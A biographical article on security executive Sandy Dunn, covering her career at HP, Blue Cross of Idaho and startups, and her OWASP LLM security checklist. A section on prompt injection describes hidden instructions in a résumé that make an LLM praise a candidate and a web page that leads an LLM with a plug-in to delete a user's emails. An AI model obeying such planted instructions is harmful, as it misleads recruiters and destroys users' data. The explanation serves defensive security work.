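# Sandy Dunn: career as a security chief and path into LLM security

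## How Dunn came to information security, as told in profiles and interviews

Sandra (Sandy) Dunn is an information security executive based in Boise, Idaho. She sold computers in the 1990s, worked on printers and then on security at Hewlett-Packard (HP), ran security for the health insurer Blue Cross of Idaho, and then moved to startups. In 2023 she joined a volunteer project on the security of large language models and started its checklist for organisations that want to use them. She came to the subject as a corporate security chief, a job that involves deciding whether staff may use new tools.

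The usual title for that person is chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for protecting an organisation's systems and data. Dunn told Pettit, in *CISO Interview Series*, that CISOs come from IT, compliance, law, risk or general business, and that all of them need to understand how security fits their company. With a business that is just starting out, Dunn asks what it needs to protect, from whom, how, and who will be angry if it fails. Technical knowledge helps a CISO judge how serious a problem is, however alarmed the person reporting it is. Dunn gave the example of an IT administrator who was certain that network privileges at the company were out of control. Dunn went through the details with her and found no crisis.

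A large language model (LLM), such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Dunn explained why LLMs are awkward to secure in *OWASP LLM AI Security & Governance Checklist*, a January 2024 interview on the podcast Redefining CyberSecurity. A programmer who writes a database query can keep the command separate from the user's input, so the database never treats that input as a command. An LLM receives instructions and user input together as one stretch of text. When a user asked New York City's small-business chatbot a business question and then requested a poem about a wizard, it answered both requests, and the city paid for the computing, though the poem did no harm.

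The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a nonprofit whose volunteers publish free guidance on software security. It cannot make anyone follow that guidance, which Dunn considers a strength, along with its independence from any one company or country. OWASP was already known for its "Top 10" list of weaknesses in web applications. In the spring of 2023, Steve Wilson, a software executive, began work on a counterpart for LLMs, as he recounts in O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. Dunn's checklist developed alongside the LLM list.

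| Dates | Organisation | Post |
|---|---|---|
| From 1995 | Micron PC | Computer sales by telephone |
| 2001 to c. 2017 | Hewlett-Packard | Competitive intelligence on printers, then several security posts |
| c. 2017 to c. early 2022 | Blue Cross of Idaho | IT security architect, then CISO (by June 2018) |
| By February 2022 | Boise State University | Adjunct instructor, alongside other posts |
| From February 2022 | BreachQuest | Chief information officer and chief security officer |
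| By December 2022 | Quark IQ | Founder and lead consultant |
| From c. December 2022 | Shadowscape | CISO |
| By November 2025 | SPLX | CISO |

A "c." marks a date inferred only from a rough statement or a length of service. The first two dates come from Dunn, in SailPoint's *Sandy Dunn*, an interview on the security company's website. In that interview, Dunn counted 16 years at HP, eight as a contractor and eight as an employee. The press release on Dunn's appointment, BreachQuest (2022), gives nearly 15 years at HP, followed by five at Blue Cross. Either way, the move to Blue Cross falls around 2017, and by June 2018 Dunn was appearing as the insurer's CISO on a podcast episode, Business Security Weekly's *Kicking Down Doors* (2018). The dates for Quark IQ and Shadowscape come from Exabeam's *Learning From a Layoff* (2022), and the SPLX post appears in SC Media's *ATT&CK → ATLAS*.

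Two accounts do not fit this table. The fullest profile, Boise State University's *Adjunct instructor Sandy Dunn*, places the start of her career at Micron PC in the early 2000s. That date is almost certainly too late. Dunn remembers persuading customers to upgrade to two-gigabyte hard drives, a size typical of the mid-1990s, and a 2018 biography, SC Media's *Sandy Dunn, CISO*, credited her with more than 24 years in the industry.

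The accounts also disagree about Dunn's start at HP, and this discrepancy is harder to explain than the other. Exabeam's *Embracing Change and Growth in Cybersecurity Leadership* (2023), a company blog post about a podcast interview, says Dunn started out as a software developer at HP and quotes her as saying she worked on firewalls there in the 1990s. Dunn told both SailPoint and Redefining CyberSecurity that HP hired her in about 2001 for a job involving printers, and she mentioned no developer job in either account. The 2001 version is better supported, though all these accounts rely on Dunn's memory. The number of profiles that agree is also weak evidence, because the biography on Exabeam's podcast page matches Boise State's word for word.

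### Micron PC

Micron PC was the computer-selling arm of the memory-chip maker Micron Technology. Its formal name was Micron Electronics, and its shares traded separately, according to Pennant Group's *JoAnne Stringfield*, a biography of one of its former executives. Dunn helped customers who called to buy a PC decide how much memory and disk space to order, and she advised on servers and networks before a sale. Her clients included federal agencies such as NASA, the Secret Service and the Internal Revenue Service. Dunn told Boise State that knowing the technology let her sell based on what a customer needed instead of on price. SailPoint's *Three Questions with Sandy Dunn* lists insurance and horses among the other things she sold.

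During these years Dunn earned Microsoft's MCSE, a certification for people who design and run networks of Windows machines, and got used to being the person everyone asked how things worked. When customers began to mention that they had heard of the company on the Internet, Dunn had to find out what the Internet was. Not long afterwards she downloaded Back Orifice onto the corporate network to play with it among friends. Back Orifice was a hacking tool, released in 1998, that let one person control another's Windows computer remotely.

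### Printers at Hewlett-Packard

Dunn's job at HP was competitive intelligence, the study of rivals' products and plans, and at first it had nothing to do with security. She did this work for HP's engineers, who wanted to know which competitors could become serious challengers within five years. Most of it was data and trend analysis.

The products were multifunction printers, which copy, scan and fax as well as print. They can send a scanned page straight to an email address or a network folder. To do that, they need a processor, storage, a network connection and often a stored password for the mail or file server. This makes them computers, though few people think of them that way. An intruder who gets into one may be able to read the documents passing through it, collect the password, or use the machine to reach the rest of the network. Dunn looked at all the data these devices could send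 and wondered, as she told SailPoint, "Shouldn't we care about what they're sending and to who?"

Dunn told Boise State that people were hacking printers "but no one was doing anything about it." That may well describe the mood around her, but it goes too far as a description of the whole field. In *Network Printers*, a paper written for a professional certification in handling security incidents, Hutcheson (2003) had already asked whose friends such printers were. *HP Web JetAdmin ExecuteFile* (2004), in the same collection of papers, describes a flaw in HP's printer management software. So specialists knew about the problem within two or three years of Dunn's arrival, even if the people who bought and sold printers paid little attention.

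HP eventually acknowledged the security risk of printers publicly. In ITPro's *HP announces "the world's most secure printers"*, the head of the company's LaserJet division warned that hackers go for the back door of a network, and offered more secure printers as a remedy. In a more recent HP survey of IT and security decision-makers, 35% were unsure whether a printer could be fully wiped before disposal. Because HP sells more secure printers, its warnings call for some caution.

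Dunn had no formal training in security at this point and taught herself. She listened to podcasts every week, took notes, and asked the presenters questions on their online channel. She also downloaded Nessus, a program that scans the machines on a network for known weaknesses, and has said it is amazing that HP did not fire her for some of the things she tried. She recalls only two security podcasts at the time, CyberSpeak and PaulDotCom. Podcasts barely existed before 2004 and PaulDotCom began in 2005, so the self-teaching must have come several years after the question about printers, if that goes back to 2001 as it may. The interviews do not separate the two. PaulDotCom later became Security Weekly, the network that interviewed Dunn as a CISO in 2018.

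### Later posts at HP, and the root certificates

Dunn then moved from competitive intelligence into security. Boise State lists the later posts as ACT engineer (it does not expand the abbreviation), security engineer, information security officer and product security strategist. Martin (2022), in *Cybersecurity Vet Sandy Dunn Joins BreachQuest as CIO and CSO*, also lists the last two. A security engineer or information security officer normally protects the company's own systems, while product security deals with flaws in what the company sells. At HP, product security brought Dunn back to devices like the printers. The Org's *Sandy Dunn*, an entry on a website of organisation charts, also credits Dunn with building a new product security incident response team, the group that handles reports of such flaws. The entry does not link the team to a particular employer, but HP is the most likely.

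The one task Boise State names from these years is splitting root certificates when HP broke up. HP divided in November 2015 into HP Inc., which kept the printers and PCs, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which took the servers and business services.

A digital certificate is a small file used to verify the identity of a computer, a person or a piece of software. When a laptop connects to a company server, the server presents its certificate, and the laptop checks who signed it. The signer has a certificate too, which may be signed by another signer, and the chain ends at a root certificate, which nobody else has signed. The laptop trusts the root, and therefore the certificates below it, only because an administrator or manufacturer put the root on the laptop's list of trusted roots. Anyone who holds the root's secret key can create a certificate for any name, and every machine with the root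 on its list will accept it.

Large companies often run a private root certificate authority for internal use. When such a company splits in two, the root's secret key can't be divided between the halves. If both keep a copy, each can impersonate the other's servers. If only one keeps it, the other's security depends on a separate company. The usual solution is to create a new root, install it on every device that needs it, reissue all the certificates under it, and only then remove the old one. Any device missed in the process will either stop connecting or keep trusting the wrong company. Boise State describes the job in a single phrase, so how HP did it and how large a part Dunn had remain unknown.

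Attitudes at HP seem to have changed while Dunn was there. In *What if technology isn't your business?*, a Boise State University article from Dunn's time at Blue Cross, Dunn said that people at HP had understood the risk, and that it was harder to explain in a business whose core was not technology.

### The SANS degree and the certifications

Dunn holds a master's degree in information security management from the SANS Technology Institute, the graduate school of the security training organisation SANS. The Org dates the degree to 2014, towards the end of Dunn's time at HP, and also lists a 1991 bachelor's degree in animal science and agricultural economics from Colorado State University. Both dates are plausible, but the site gives no source for either, so they would need to be checked with the two universities.

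Boise State lists twelve certifications for Dunn, one of them twice. Seven are in fairly specific security skills, three in general security knowledge, one in project management and one in software testing.

| What it attests | Certifications |
|---|---|
| General security knowledge | Security+, GSEC, CISSP |
| Management | GSLC (security leadership), GCPM (project management) |
| Penetration testing | GWAPT (web applications) |
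| Incident handling | GCIH |
| Audit and controls | GSNA (auditing systems and networks), GCCC (a standard set of critical controls) |
| Law | GLEG (data security and investigations) |
| Risk quantification | FAIR |
| Software testing | ISTQB |

The certifications that begin with G come from GIAC, the certification body attached to SANS, and usually pair with a SANS course. The GSEC course, for example, takes six days in person and includes 20 practical exercises, according to SANS Institute's *SEC401*. SANS builds GIAC exams into its graduate programmes, so much of Dunn's list probably came with the master's degree and isn't evidence of additional study.

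The CISSP, from the professional body ISC2, is the one employers most often ask security managers to have. It covers the whole field at moderate depth, and candidates must pass an exam and have several years of paid security work. GWAPT and GCIH are more hands-on. GWAPT covers penetration testing of websites and web applications, which means attacking them with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before somebody else does. GCIH covers incident handling, which means spotting an attack in progress, containing it and clearing up. Hutcheson wrote the 2003 paper on printers for the GCIH.

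FAIR, which stands for Factor Analysis of Information Risk, is a method for putting a price on a security risk. Center for Internet Security's *FAIR* sets out the parts. In simplified form they combine like this:

- loss events per year = attempted attacks per year × share of attempts that succeed
- expected yearly loss = loss events per year × cost of each event

The cost includes direct losses, such as lost work and repairs, and secondary ones, such as fines and damage to reputation. In an invented example, criminals try to get into an insurer's claims system 40 times a year and succeed in 5% of attempts, causing two loss events a year. If each costs $500,000, the expected loss is $1 million a year, and a safeguard that halves the success rate is worth up to $500,000 a year.

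Jones (2017), in *Evolving Cyberrisk Practices to Meet Board-level Reporting Needs*, argues for the method by asking whether a company director would rather read a report that calls a weakness a high risk or one that puts it at $22 million a year. Jones chaired the institute that promotes FAIR. The method's results can be no better than the guesses that go into it, but it suits a CISO who has to ask for money. Dunn reasoned in much the same way on Redefining CyberSecurity about the costly attacks on Las Vegas casinos, imagining someone who offers the chief executive a choice between spending $1 million beforehand and $7 million afterwards.

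The most recent certificate The Org lists for Dunn is for an introduction to prompt engineering, the craft of wording requests to an LLM, which Dunn took through LinkedIn in May 2023.

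## The security-chief posts and the teaching, as employers and Boise State record them

### Blue Cross of Idaho

Dunn joined Blue Cross of Idaho in about 2017 as an IT security architect. An architect designs a company's defences, including how to divide up the network, who may log in to which system, and which data to encrypt. A CISO decides which of those defences the company should pay for, and answers to its executives when one fails. Dunn was CISO by June 2018, when Business Security Weekly interviewed her, so she was promoted within about eighteen months. Exabeam's *The New CISO Podcast Episode 82* (2022) credits her with eight years as a CISO at a healthcare company and a startup. The known dates allow fewer than six, even if her time as an architect is included.

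To pay a claim, a health insurer has to know who received treatment, from whom, when and for what. US law calls this protected health information. Unlike a stolen card number, a medical history cannot be replaced. According to Boise State University, guarding patient data was one of the insurer's top priorities because thousands of people would suffer if someone altered the records, held them to ransom or lost them.

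An intruder gained access to patient records at Blue Cross of Idaho while Dunn was CISO. The Associated Press (2019) reported that on 21 March 2019 the intruder entered the section of the company's website for doctors and hospitals and tried to redirect a payment due to one of them. Blue Cross stopped the fraud and secured the site that day. The next day it found that the intruder had also opened remittance documents, which show providers which patients and procedures a payment covers. The documents contained names, subscriber numbers, treatment dates and procedure codes, but no Social Security or bank account numbers. Blue Cross said about 5,600 of its 560,000 customers were affected. The HIPAA Journal's *Blue Cross of Idaho Website Hacked and Attempts Made to Reroute Payments* (2019) later added the federal health department's figure of 6,045. Neither report mentions Dunn, and an executive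 vice president spoke for the company.

The breach is useful evidence because most other accounts of Dunn's work at Blue Cross come from people with a reason to praise it. BreachQuest wrote that Dunn had "revolutionized" the insurer's security practices, but it was announcing her next job and presenting a new executive to customers and investors. The announcement is a good enough source for her new title, the date and her last employer, but it is very weak evidence of how well the insurer's defences worked. The breach doesn't settle that either. Stopping the fraud on the same day was a good result, if Blue Cross's own account is right, but an intruder did get in, and well-run companies have breaches too. Audit results, or yearly figures for how quickly the team spotted intruders, would be much better evidence, but companies seldom publish them.

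Dunn told Boise State that security was harder to explain at the insurer than at HP. An engineer who designs printers already knows what a stored password is for, but a claims clerk has no particular reason to. Dunn worked mostly with engineers and security staff at HP, so she may have met the people there who were most likely to understand. Still, the difference affects a CISO's daily work, because executives who can't follow the explanation can't sensibly decide how much to spend.

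Much of what Dunn told Pettit, apparently while she worked at the insurer, concerns this problem. Her team was rewriting its policies in "human friendly language". It sent employees monthly videos about protecting their own families and finances, on the theory that people who learn to protect their own accounts will do the same at work. When an employee caused a problem by accident or because they lacked information, Dunn considered it her own failure and asked whether the training had left something out or been too technical. She also placed security staff with the developers and testers so that security became part of a program's design.

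Insurers face many audits, and Dunn kept one master list of security controls, based on a published framework, that her team could match to whatever framework an auditor asked about. She distinguished passing an audit from being secure. She told Pettit that a car for family road trips and a car for a head of state need different protection, and that somebody has to ask what the car is for before choosing that protection.

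On the 22 December 2021 episode of the podcast Business Security Weekly, *The Art of Negotiation* (2021), Dunn described herself in her early days as a "hostage negotiator" who was always bargaining between the business teams and the security team. By 2021, according to SC Media's summary, she wanted to be a "business listener". Instead of taking both sides' demands as given and looking for a trade, a listener first finds out what the business is trying to do, which may show that half the demands were unnecessary. Dunn also talked about knowledge management. In her interview with Pettit, this meant whether employees can find answers to security questions themselves, and whether the security team writes down what it learns or loses it until the next crisis.

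Dunn told SailPoint about a crowded horse event "many years ago" where strangers demanded that she and a friend move their trailer. Dunn was ready for a fight, but her friend smiled, agreed that their horses needed room, and asked them how she should park. They pointed to a spot about six inches away and wished the pair luck. From then on, Dunn said, she tried to see every business disagreement from the other team's side and to give that team a share in the solution. She says this has helped her career more than everything else combined.

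### BreachQuest

Dunn left Blue Cross at the start of 2022. "I just wasn't growing at the level I personally wanted to grow," she told Exabeam. She left behind a team she liked and a group of CISOs at other Blue Cross insurers who helped one another.

BreachQuest, in Dallas, sold incident response to companies whose networks criminals had broken into. Much of the early work in a response is collecting data from machines the responders have never seen. BreachQuest was building software, the Priori Platform, to prepare companies for this before an attack and to automate part of the response. One aim was to cut "dwell time", how long an intruder stays in a network before being removed. The company had launched publicly in August 2021 with $4.4 million in seed funding from the venture firm Slow Ventures, two founders of the dating app Tinder, and the founder of the security company Lookout.

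BreachQuest gave Dunn two different titles in its announcement of 2 February 2022. In the main text she is chief information officer and chief security officer (CIO and CSO), but in the headline and the line attributing her quotation she is chief information security officer (CISO). A CIO runs the technology a company uses, while a CISO protects it, which sometimes means telling the CIO to slow down.

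The double title is better supported. BreachQuest wrote that Dunn was responsible for information technology strategy as well as security practices, which is more than a CISO normally does. Martin also reported the double title, but from the same announcement, so that report is not independent evidence. "CISO" was probably shorthand, since people in the trade usually use it for whoever runs security and it had been Dunn's title for years.

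Shaun Gordon, BreachQuest's chief executive, said Dunn's healthcare experience would help the company build trust with users in tightly regulated markets. BreachQuest needed customers soon. It had about 40 employees that month, according to Coverager's *Resilience acquires BreachQuest*. Assuming each cost $150,000 a year, the annual payroll would have been $6 million, well above the seed round.

Dunn worked at a startup for seven months before it laid her off. Exabeam's published summaries of her interview do not name the company, but BreachQuest is the only startup that fits between Blue Cross and the end of 2022. Seven months from February puts the layoff in about September. The day before the layoff, someone had asked her to hold mock job interviews and give career advice to students.

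Dunn said she trusted the company too much before it had earned her trust. She told Exabeam she should have noticed sooner that she was "not 100% sure they understand how software development goes." She advises others to study how startups work and to ask for evidence that the plan is sound before joining one. She said the layoff embarrassed her but that she would not trade the experience. BreachQuest may have seen things differently. The company later shrank, which partly supports her account, though a startup can run short of money even if it understands software well.

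BreachQuest was still operating, though much reduced, when Exabeam's writer referred in June 2023 to the startup's "eventual failure". The cyber-risk and insurance company Resilience bought it in February 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Resilience Acquires Texas-Based BreachQuest* (2024). By then it had about nine employees. The companies did not disclose the price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resilience acquires BreachQuest to enhance cyber risk management and incident response* (2024), so outsiders cannot tell whether the investors got their money back.

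BreachQuest had started out in response to ransomware, but Resilience wanted its software mainly for business email compromise, a fraud that cost victims more than $2.7 billion in 2022 by the US government's count. Dunn had described a typical case to Pettit. An attacker got into the email system of an acquaintance's startup, learned how its people wrote, joined an exchange with a supplier and sent a false invoice for $49,000. The startup paid, and nobody noticed for two weeks. BreachQuest's software connects to a company's cloud email and office programs and examines past activity, which helps investigators establish what happened and contain it faster.

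### QuarkIQ and Shadowscape

By the end of December 2022 Dunn had a consultancy, QuarkIQ (also written Quark IQ). Infosecurity Magazine lists her as "CISO, Quark IQ" and mentions fractional CISO consulting. A fractional CISO works part-time for several companies, each too small to employ its own. The title therefore describes a quite different job from the one she held at Blue Cross, where she ran security for an insurer with more than half a million customers. An SC Media biography is consistent with this reading, describing QuarkIQ as the company through which Dunn sells consulting and calling her an adviser to numerous startups. Neither source names a client or indicates how much work there was.

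The firm evidence that Dunn was CISO at Shadowscape begins in June 2023, when both Exabeam and Boise State University described her as holding the post. She may have started in December 2022, since an Exabeam page dated 29 December 2022 says she had "just signed on" there as CISO. But the biography on that page comes from Boise State's June 2023 profile, including the misspelling "Shadowcape", so someone edited the page at least five months after its date. Exabeam's fuller notes on the episode mention only the consultancy.

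Shadowscape is a security firm that works largely for suppliers to the US military. According to Coalfire Federal's *Shadowscape*, an entry in a marketplace for such suppliers, the firm prepares companies for CMMC, the certification the Defense Department uses to check that contractors protect sensitive information, and trains CMMC assessors. It also offers penetration testing and incident response, and hires out CISOs. The entry is more recent than Dunn's arrival, so some of these services may be too.

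At a firm like this, a CISO may protect the firm, advise its clients, or both. The Org gives Dunn's title as "Chief Information Security Officer, Advisor", and Boise State wrote that she was helping to build the company's portfolio. Both descriptions suggest that much of the job was developing services to sell. The Org also credits her with setting performance measures and building up the team, but gives no figures.

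### Teaching at Boise State

Dunn began teaching while she was still at Blue Cross. In an interview about three years after she left HP, she told SailPoint that she had just become an adjunct (part-time) professor, which puts the start at around 2020. SailPoint printed the university as "PSU", almost certainly a mistake for BSU.

Her reason came from hiring. Dunn had trouble filling security posts, she told Boise State, and was frustrated by recent graduates who could not think through a complex problem or communicate well. When Sin Ming Loo, the director of the university's Cyber Operations and Resilience programme, offered her the chance to teach, she took it. She compared creating a course to jumping out of a plane without a parachute. (For joining the startup, she told Exabeam, she had at least grabbed one.)

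The second reason Dunn gave SailPoint was that young people want to be the hackers they see in films and on front pages, while the better jobs are in defence, as architects, builders and auditors. She had once spent a day at a high school talking about security, with stories about espionage and a near-miss nuclear war, and found one student interested in computers and one in cybersecurity.

The three courses that Boise State named in 2023 match these concerns. None of them is about hacking.

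| Course | Title |
|---|---|
| CPS 301 | Information Assurance and Critical Thinking |
| CORE 405 | Cyber Project Management and Design |
| CORE 480 | Finishing Foundations/Capstone |

Information assurance means keeping data accurate, private and available to the people who need it. In the capstone at the end of the degree, students apply what they have learned to a realistic problem.

Dunn said the hard part for students is "that there is no one right answer." Many arrive expecting security to be black and white. She tells them that there are many correct answers and sends them to search the internet for some. As in her comparison of the two cars, the right protection depends on what it is for, so two companies may sensibly protect the same software differently. Not every answer is equally good, so a student still has to say what needs protecting and why the proposed measure would help.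 Dunn had found that sort of reasoning lacking in job applicants. Her favourite office hours are those when a student who already works in IT brings in a problem from the job.

Boise State's profile is good evidence of what Dunn taught in 2023 and how she explained it. It includes no student evaluations or figures on the jobs her students later got, so it is poor evidence of how well she taught. It also ends with an invitation to apply to the programme, and its author, Marissa Wilson, has the same name as a graduate who now teaches there.

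Dunn has probably stopped teaching in the programme. Boise State University's *Cyber Operations and Resilience Instructors* page listed 25 people on 23 November 2026, and she was not among them. The page tends to keep old information. One instructor's entry still describes BlackBerry's purchase of the security company Cylance, completed in 2019, as recent. Her name is therefore less likely to have been left off by accident, though an adjunct can also skip a term and come back. The biography with SC Media's summary of the "hostage negotiator" interview still calls her an adjunct professor. Someone updated it after she became CISO of the AI security company SPLX, so she may have left fairly recently, or the teaching role may be outdated text that was never removed.

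Dunn also had advisory roles at the university by February 2022. She advised its cybersecurity consortium on healthcare and banking and sat on the board of its Institute for Pervasive Cybersecurity. According to Boise State University's *Industry Advisory Board*, board members advise the institute on what employers expect, what research industry needs, what the courses should cover and how to recruit and place students. This gave Dunn a second way to act on her complaint about graduates. The university still listed her as a member in August 2026, but the entry does not confirm that she was still on the board, because it called her CISO of Shadowscape, a title that was out of date by November 2025.

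## How Dunn joined the OWASP project, in Dunn's account and in dated documents

### The Top 10 for LLM Applications

In the spring of 2023, Steve Wilson looked for research on LLM security and found plenty about AI in general but little about LLMs. In his O'Reilly book, he recalls having ChatGPT summarise the papers and blog posts he found. He then showed it a few entries from OWASP's list for web applications and asked it to draft a Top 10 for LLMs in the same format. He sent the draft to Jeff Williams, a founder of OWASP and a colleague at Contrast Security who had written the first web list in 2001. Wilson didn't mention that ChatGPT had written most of the draft, and Williams encouraged him to continue. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*, Wilson produced that first version in one weekend, and OWASP approved the project in May.

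Wilson had expected 10 or 15 people to be interested. By the time he spoke to ReversingLabs for *OWASP readies Top 10 for LLM app sec risk*, 260 had signed up. The group gave itself eight weeks. Members wrote up 43 possible threats and voted in several rounds to narrow them to ten, and OWASP (2023) published version 1.0 on 1 August.

The list was for software developers. Wilson told Infosecurity Magazine that OWASP had always focused on developers, and that those putting LLMs into their own applications needed to know the risks first because they were connecting critical systems and data to the models. John Sotiropoulos, a member of the core group, thought technology leaders could also use the list as a compass. But a CISO whose company only wanted to let its staff use ChatGPT would have found little in it about contracts, staff rules or insurance.

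### Prompt injection

The first risk on the list is prompt injection. Because an LLM receives instructions and other text together, an attacker can get it to follow instructions its operator never intended. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the chat, for instance telling a support chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions and search a private database. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the instructions in a web page or file and waits for someone else's LLM to read it.

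Version 1.1 of the list (OWASP, 2023) gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a résumé telling any LLM to call the candidate excellent. When a recruiter asks an LLM to summarise the résumé and say whether the applicant is any good, the LLM answers yes, whatever else the résumé contains. In a worse case, a user asks an LLM to summarise a web page that contains an instruction to delete the user's emails. If the LLM has a plug-in that can delete emails, it may delete them.

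OWASP concedes that there is no foolproof way to prevent this inside the LLM. It mostly advises limiting the damage by giving the LLM only the access it needs and having the application ask the user before it sends or deletes an email. If the plug-in could only read messages, the instruction on the web page would have no effect. These are old security measures applied to a new weakness, and the checklist takes the same approach.

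Sotiropoulos said prompt injection ranked first because every LLM is exposed to it, however people use the model, while a faulty plug-in matters only to those who have plug-ins. Prompt injection is still first in the 2026 edition, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

### Dunn's account

Dunn expected little of ChatGPT. She told Redefining CyberSecurity that every vendor who visited had wanted to talk about AI and had promised more than it delivered. She waited about 30 days after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to try it, so she first used it around the new year, when she had just become a consultant. She then realized how different it was, and said she had never seen anything happen so quickly in all her years in technology.

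Dunn also worried that no one could yet anticipate what people would do with LLMs. She pointed to a much simpler device, Apple's tag for finding lost keys, which people had used for stalking and murder in ways its engineers had not foreseen.

To work out which threats mattered, Dunn joined groups on Slack and Discord, including the Top 10 project's Slack channel, which OWASP keeps open to anyone who signs up. She listened, attended a couple of meetings and liked the way Wilson led them. Then she told him her idea for a checklist. As she remembers it, Wilson said it sounded great, proposed making it a sub-project and told her to go ahead. She rewrote the checklist about five times because the technology kept changing and other members kept sending comments.

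The idea came from talking to other security people, who seemed to her to be at one of two extremes. Some were ready to connect LLMs to their email and financial accounts, just as reports of indirect prompt injection were appearing. Others meant to block LLMs altogether. Dunn told the second group that their blocks probably weren't working, because their staff could reach so many plug-ins and rival chatbots. She also thought a ban would leave a company's defenders with pitchforks against attackers with guns. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Releases Security Checklist for Generative AI Deployment*, she described CISOs who were confused about what to consider and where to start.

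### What the dated documents add

The best check on this account is the project's newsletter for September 2023, written before anyone could know whether the checklist would succeed. OWASP (2023) announced "our very first sub-project led by Sandy Dunn" and dated its kick-off to 28 September. The phrase most naturally means that the Top 10 project had never had a sub-project before, though it could conceivably mean the first of several that Dunn would lead. The other teams in that issue, such as those for translation and diagrams, were working on the Top 10 itself.

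The newsletter also supports Dunn's account of her motive. In it, OWASP promised a checklist that would avoid both extreme scepticism and uncritical acceptance, the same two extremes Dunn described on the podcast some months later. The newsletter does not show whose idea the checklist was or how long Dunn had been listening before she spoke up. Version 1.1 of the Top 10, from October, lists her among its core team and contributors, so by then she had a recognised role in the wider project.

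Dunn told Infosecurity Magazine that she began work on the checklist in August 2023. That is plausible, since the Top 10 had come out on the first of the month and the kick-off was eight weeks later, but her statement is the only evidence for it. The earliest entry in the checklist's revision table is an "initial draft" dated 1 November, with Dunn as the only author. She may have spent the previous three months on unnumbered versions, which would fit the five rewrites.

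| Stage | Planned in September 2023 | Date in the revision table |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 15 October 2023 | 1 November 2023 |
| Public comment | 15 November 2023 | 6 December 2023 |
| Version 1.0 | 1 December 2023 | 19 February 2024 |

Version 1.0 was therefore eleven weeks late, but Dunn's "AI Threat Mind Map" may have appeared on 15 October 2023, the day planned for the first draft. A list of AI security resources on Ecosyste.ms gives that date for the map.

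The revision table in *LLM AI Cybersecurity & Governance Checklist* (Dunn, 2024) has at least one mistake. It dates version 0.9 to 15 February 2023, before the project existed. The year is evidently a typo, and the draft came four days before version 1.0. The November and December dates look more reliable because they were already in the public draft, *LLM AI Security & Governance Checklist* (Dunn, 2023), which was open for comment when Dunn appeared on the podcast.

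Version 1.1 is harder to date. OWASP's *LLM Applications Cybersecurity and Governance Checklist v1.1* (2024) is a web page dated 7 May 2024. But OWASP's history of the project says the "CISO Checklist" was released in April 2024, which is after version 1.0 came out but before the date on that page. The history is carelessly written in places, and describes the checklist and a different guide, released that October, in identical words. April could still be right if the team finished version 1.1 some weeks before the page went up.

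### What the checklist contains

Version 1.0 is 32 pages long. It first explains LLMs and their risks, then describes five ways for an organisation to deploy one. At one end, staff use a public chatbot, which is convenient but sends the organisation's text to outside computers. At the other, the organisation trains its own model on private data, which gives it the most control but takes the most money and skill. The main part is a checklist covering 13 areas, five of them new since the December draft.

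| Area | Boxes, December 2023 | Boxes, February 2024 | An example from version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial risk | 5 | 3 | Check whether password resets by voice recognition are still safe |
| Threat modelling | none | 7 | Ask how an attacker could use AI to deceive the company's customers |
| AI asset inventory | 6 | 6 | List the AI services already in use and their owners |
| Security and privacy training | 3 | 5 | Warn staff about cloned voices |
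| Business cases | 6 | 6 | "Better knowledge management" |
| Governance | 6 | 6 | Publish which AI tools employees may use |
| Legal | 13 | 14 | Review insurance, which may not fully cover AI |
| Regulatory | 10 | 10 | Ask how the model in a hiring tool was trained |
| Using or implementing LLMs | 14 | 14 | Rehearse an incident that involves an LLM |
| Testing and evaluation | none | 2 | Report to executives on a model's reliability |
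| Model cards and risk cards | none | 3 | Read the developer's own account of a model's limits |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | none | 2 | Links on letting an LLM look things up in a store of documents |
| AI red teaming | none | 1 | Attack the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses |

Threat modelling means working out in advance how an attacker could harm a system. The topic was only partly new in February, because two of its questions had appeared in the draft under adversarial risk.

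Much of this is work for a CISO. A programmer can limit what an LLM's plug-in can do, but usually can't renegotiate the company's insurance or decide which executive answers for its AI. For assigning that responsibility, the checklist recommends a RACI chart, a table of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. Version 1.0 also warns about "shadow AI", meaning tools that employees use without approval or that arrive in an update to software the company already has. Dunn had made the same point on the podcast, saying that a company using the personnel software Workday already had AI, whether or not it had decided to.

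The December draft already had the RACI chart, the insurance review and the incident plans. Most of what the team added by February concerns testing models, documenting them or supplying them with information. That suggests the management material came from Dunn, but 12 people had contributed by December and 15 by February, so outsiders cannot trace a particular item to her. Version 1.1, which another website reposted as Dunn (2025), *LLM AI Cybersecurity*, does credit its diagrams of threat types and deployment options to "sdunn".

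Dunn told Redefining CyberSecurity that she starts with the business case, and compared putting an LLM into an unprepared company to throwing a stick of dynamite into a dysfunctional bike factory in the hope of making it more efficient. However, business cases are the fourth area of the checklist in the draft that was public at the time, and the fifth in version 1.0. She may have been describing how she would use the document.

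Dunn told Infosecurity Magazine that she wanted readers to take away four things:

- Generative AI differs so much from earlier technology that protecting an organisation from its risks takes a completely different mindset.
- Attackers have the advantage, because there is so much to defend, so the first thing to deal with is how fast they can use AI to speed up their attacks.
- An organisation should plan its use of AI as a whole.
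- Existing laws already matter, even though few AI laws are in force. Her example was the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law.

The first of these is in some tension with the checklist, in which Dunn and the team wrote that long-established practices are still the best way to find and fix security problems. About ten of its 32 pages list other free resources for doing so, from OWASP and from MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues attackers' methods. The two views are compatible if the new mindset means expecting an LLM to misbehave and the old practices limit what happens when it does. Dunn also included the older material because she wanted companies to use the excitement about AI to improve the rest of their security.

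### The legal material and the AI Exchange

An early version of the checklist covered more law. Dunn told Redefining CyberSecurity that she had begun with US state privacy laws, then started adding those of India, China and Spain because OWASP is a worldwide organisation. She came to think that the subject was bigger than LLMs and belonged with a broader OWASP group led by Rob van der Veer. She also told Infosecurity Magazine that the team had found the draft too US-centric and decided to keep the legal part general. The checklist's title also narrowed, from "Artificial Intelligence" in September 2023 to "LLM AI" by December.

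After the cuts, the legal and regulatory areas still account for 24 of the 79 boxes in version 1.0, more than any other subject. They are also still rather US-focused. The team widened an item about state rules to cover countries and other governments, but it also added more US states to the items on employee monitoring and facial recognition.

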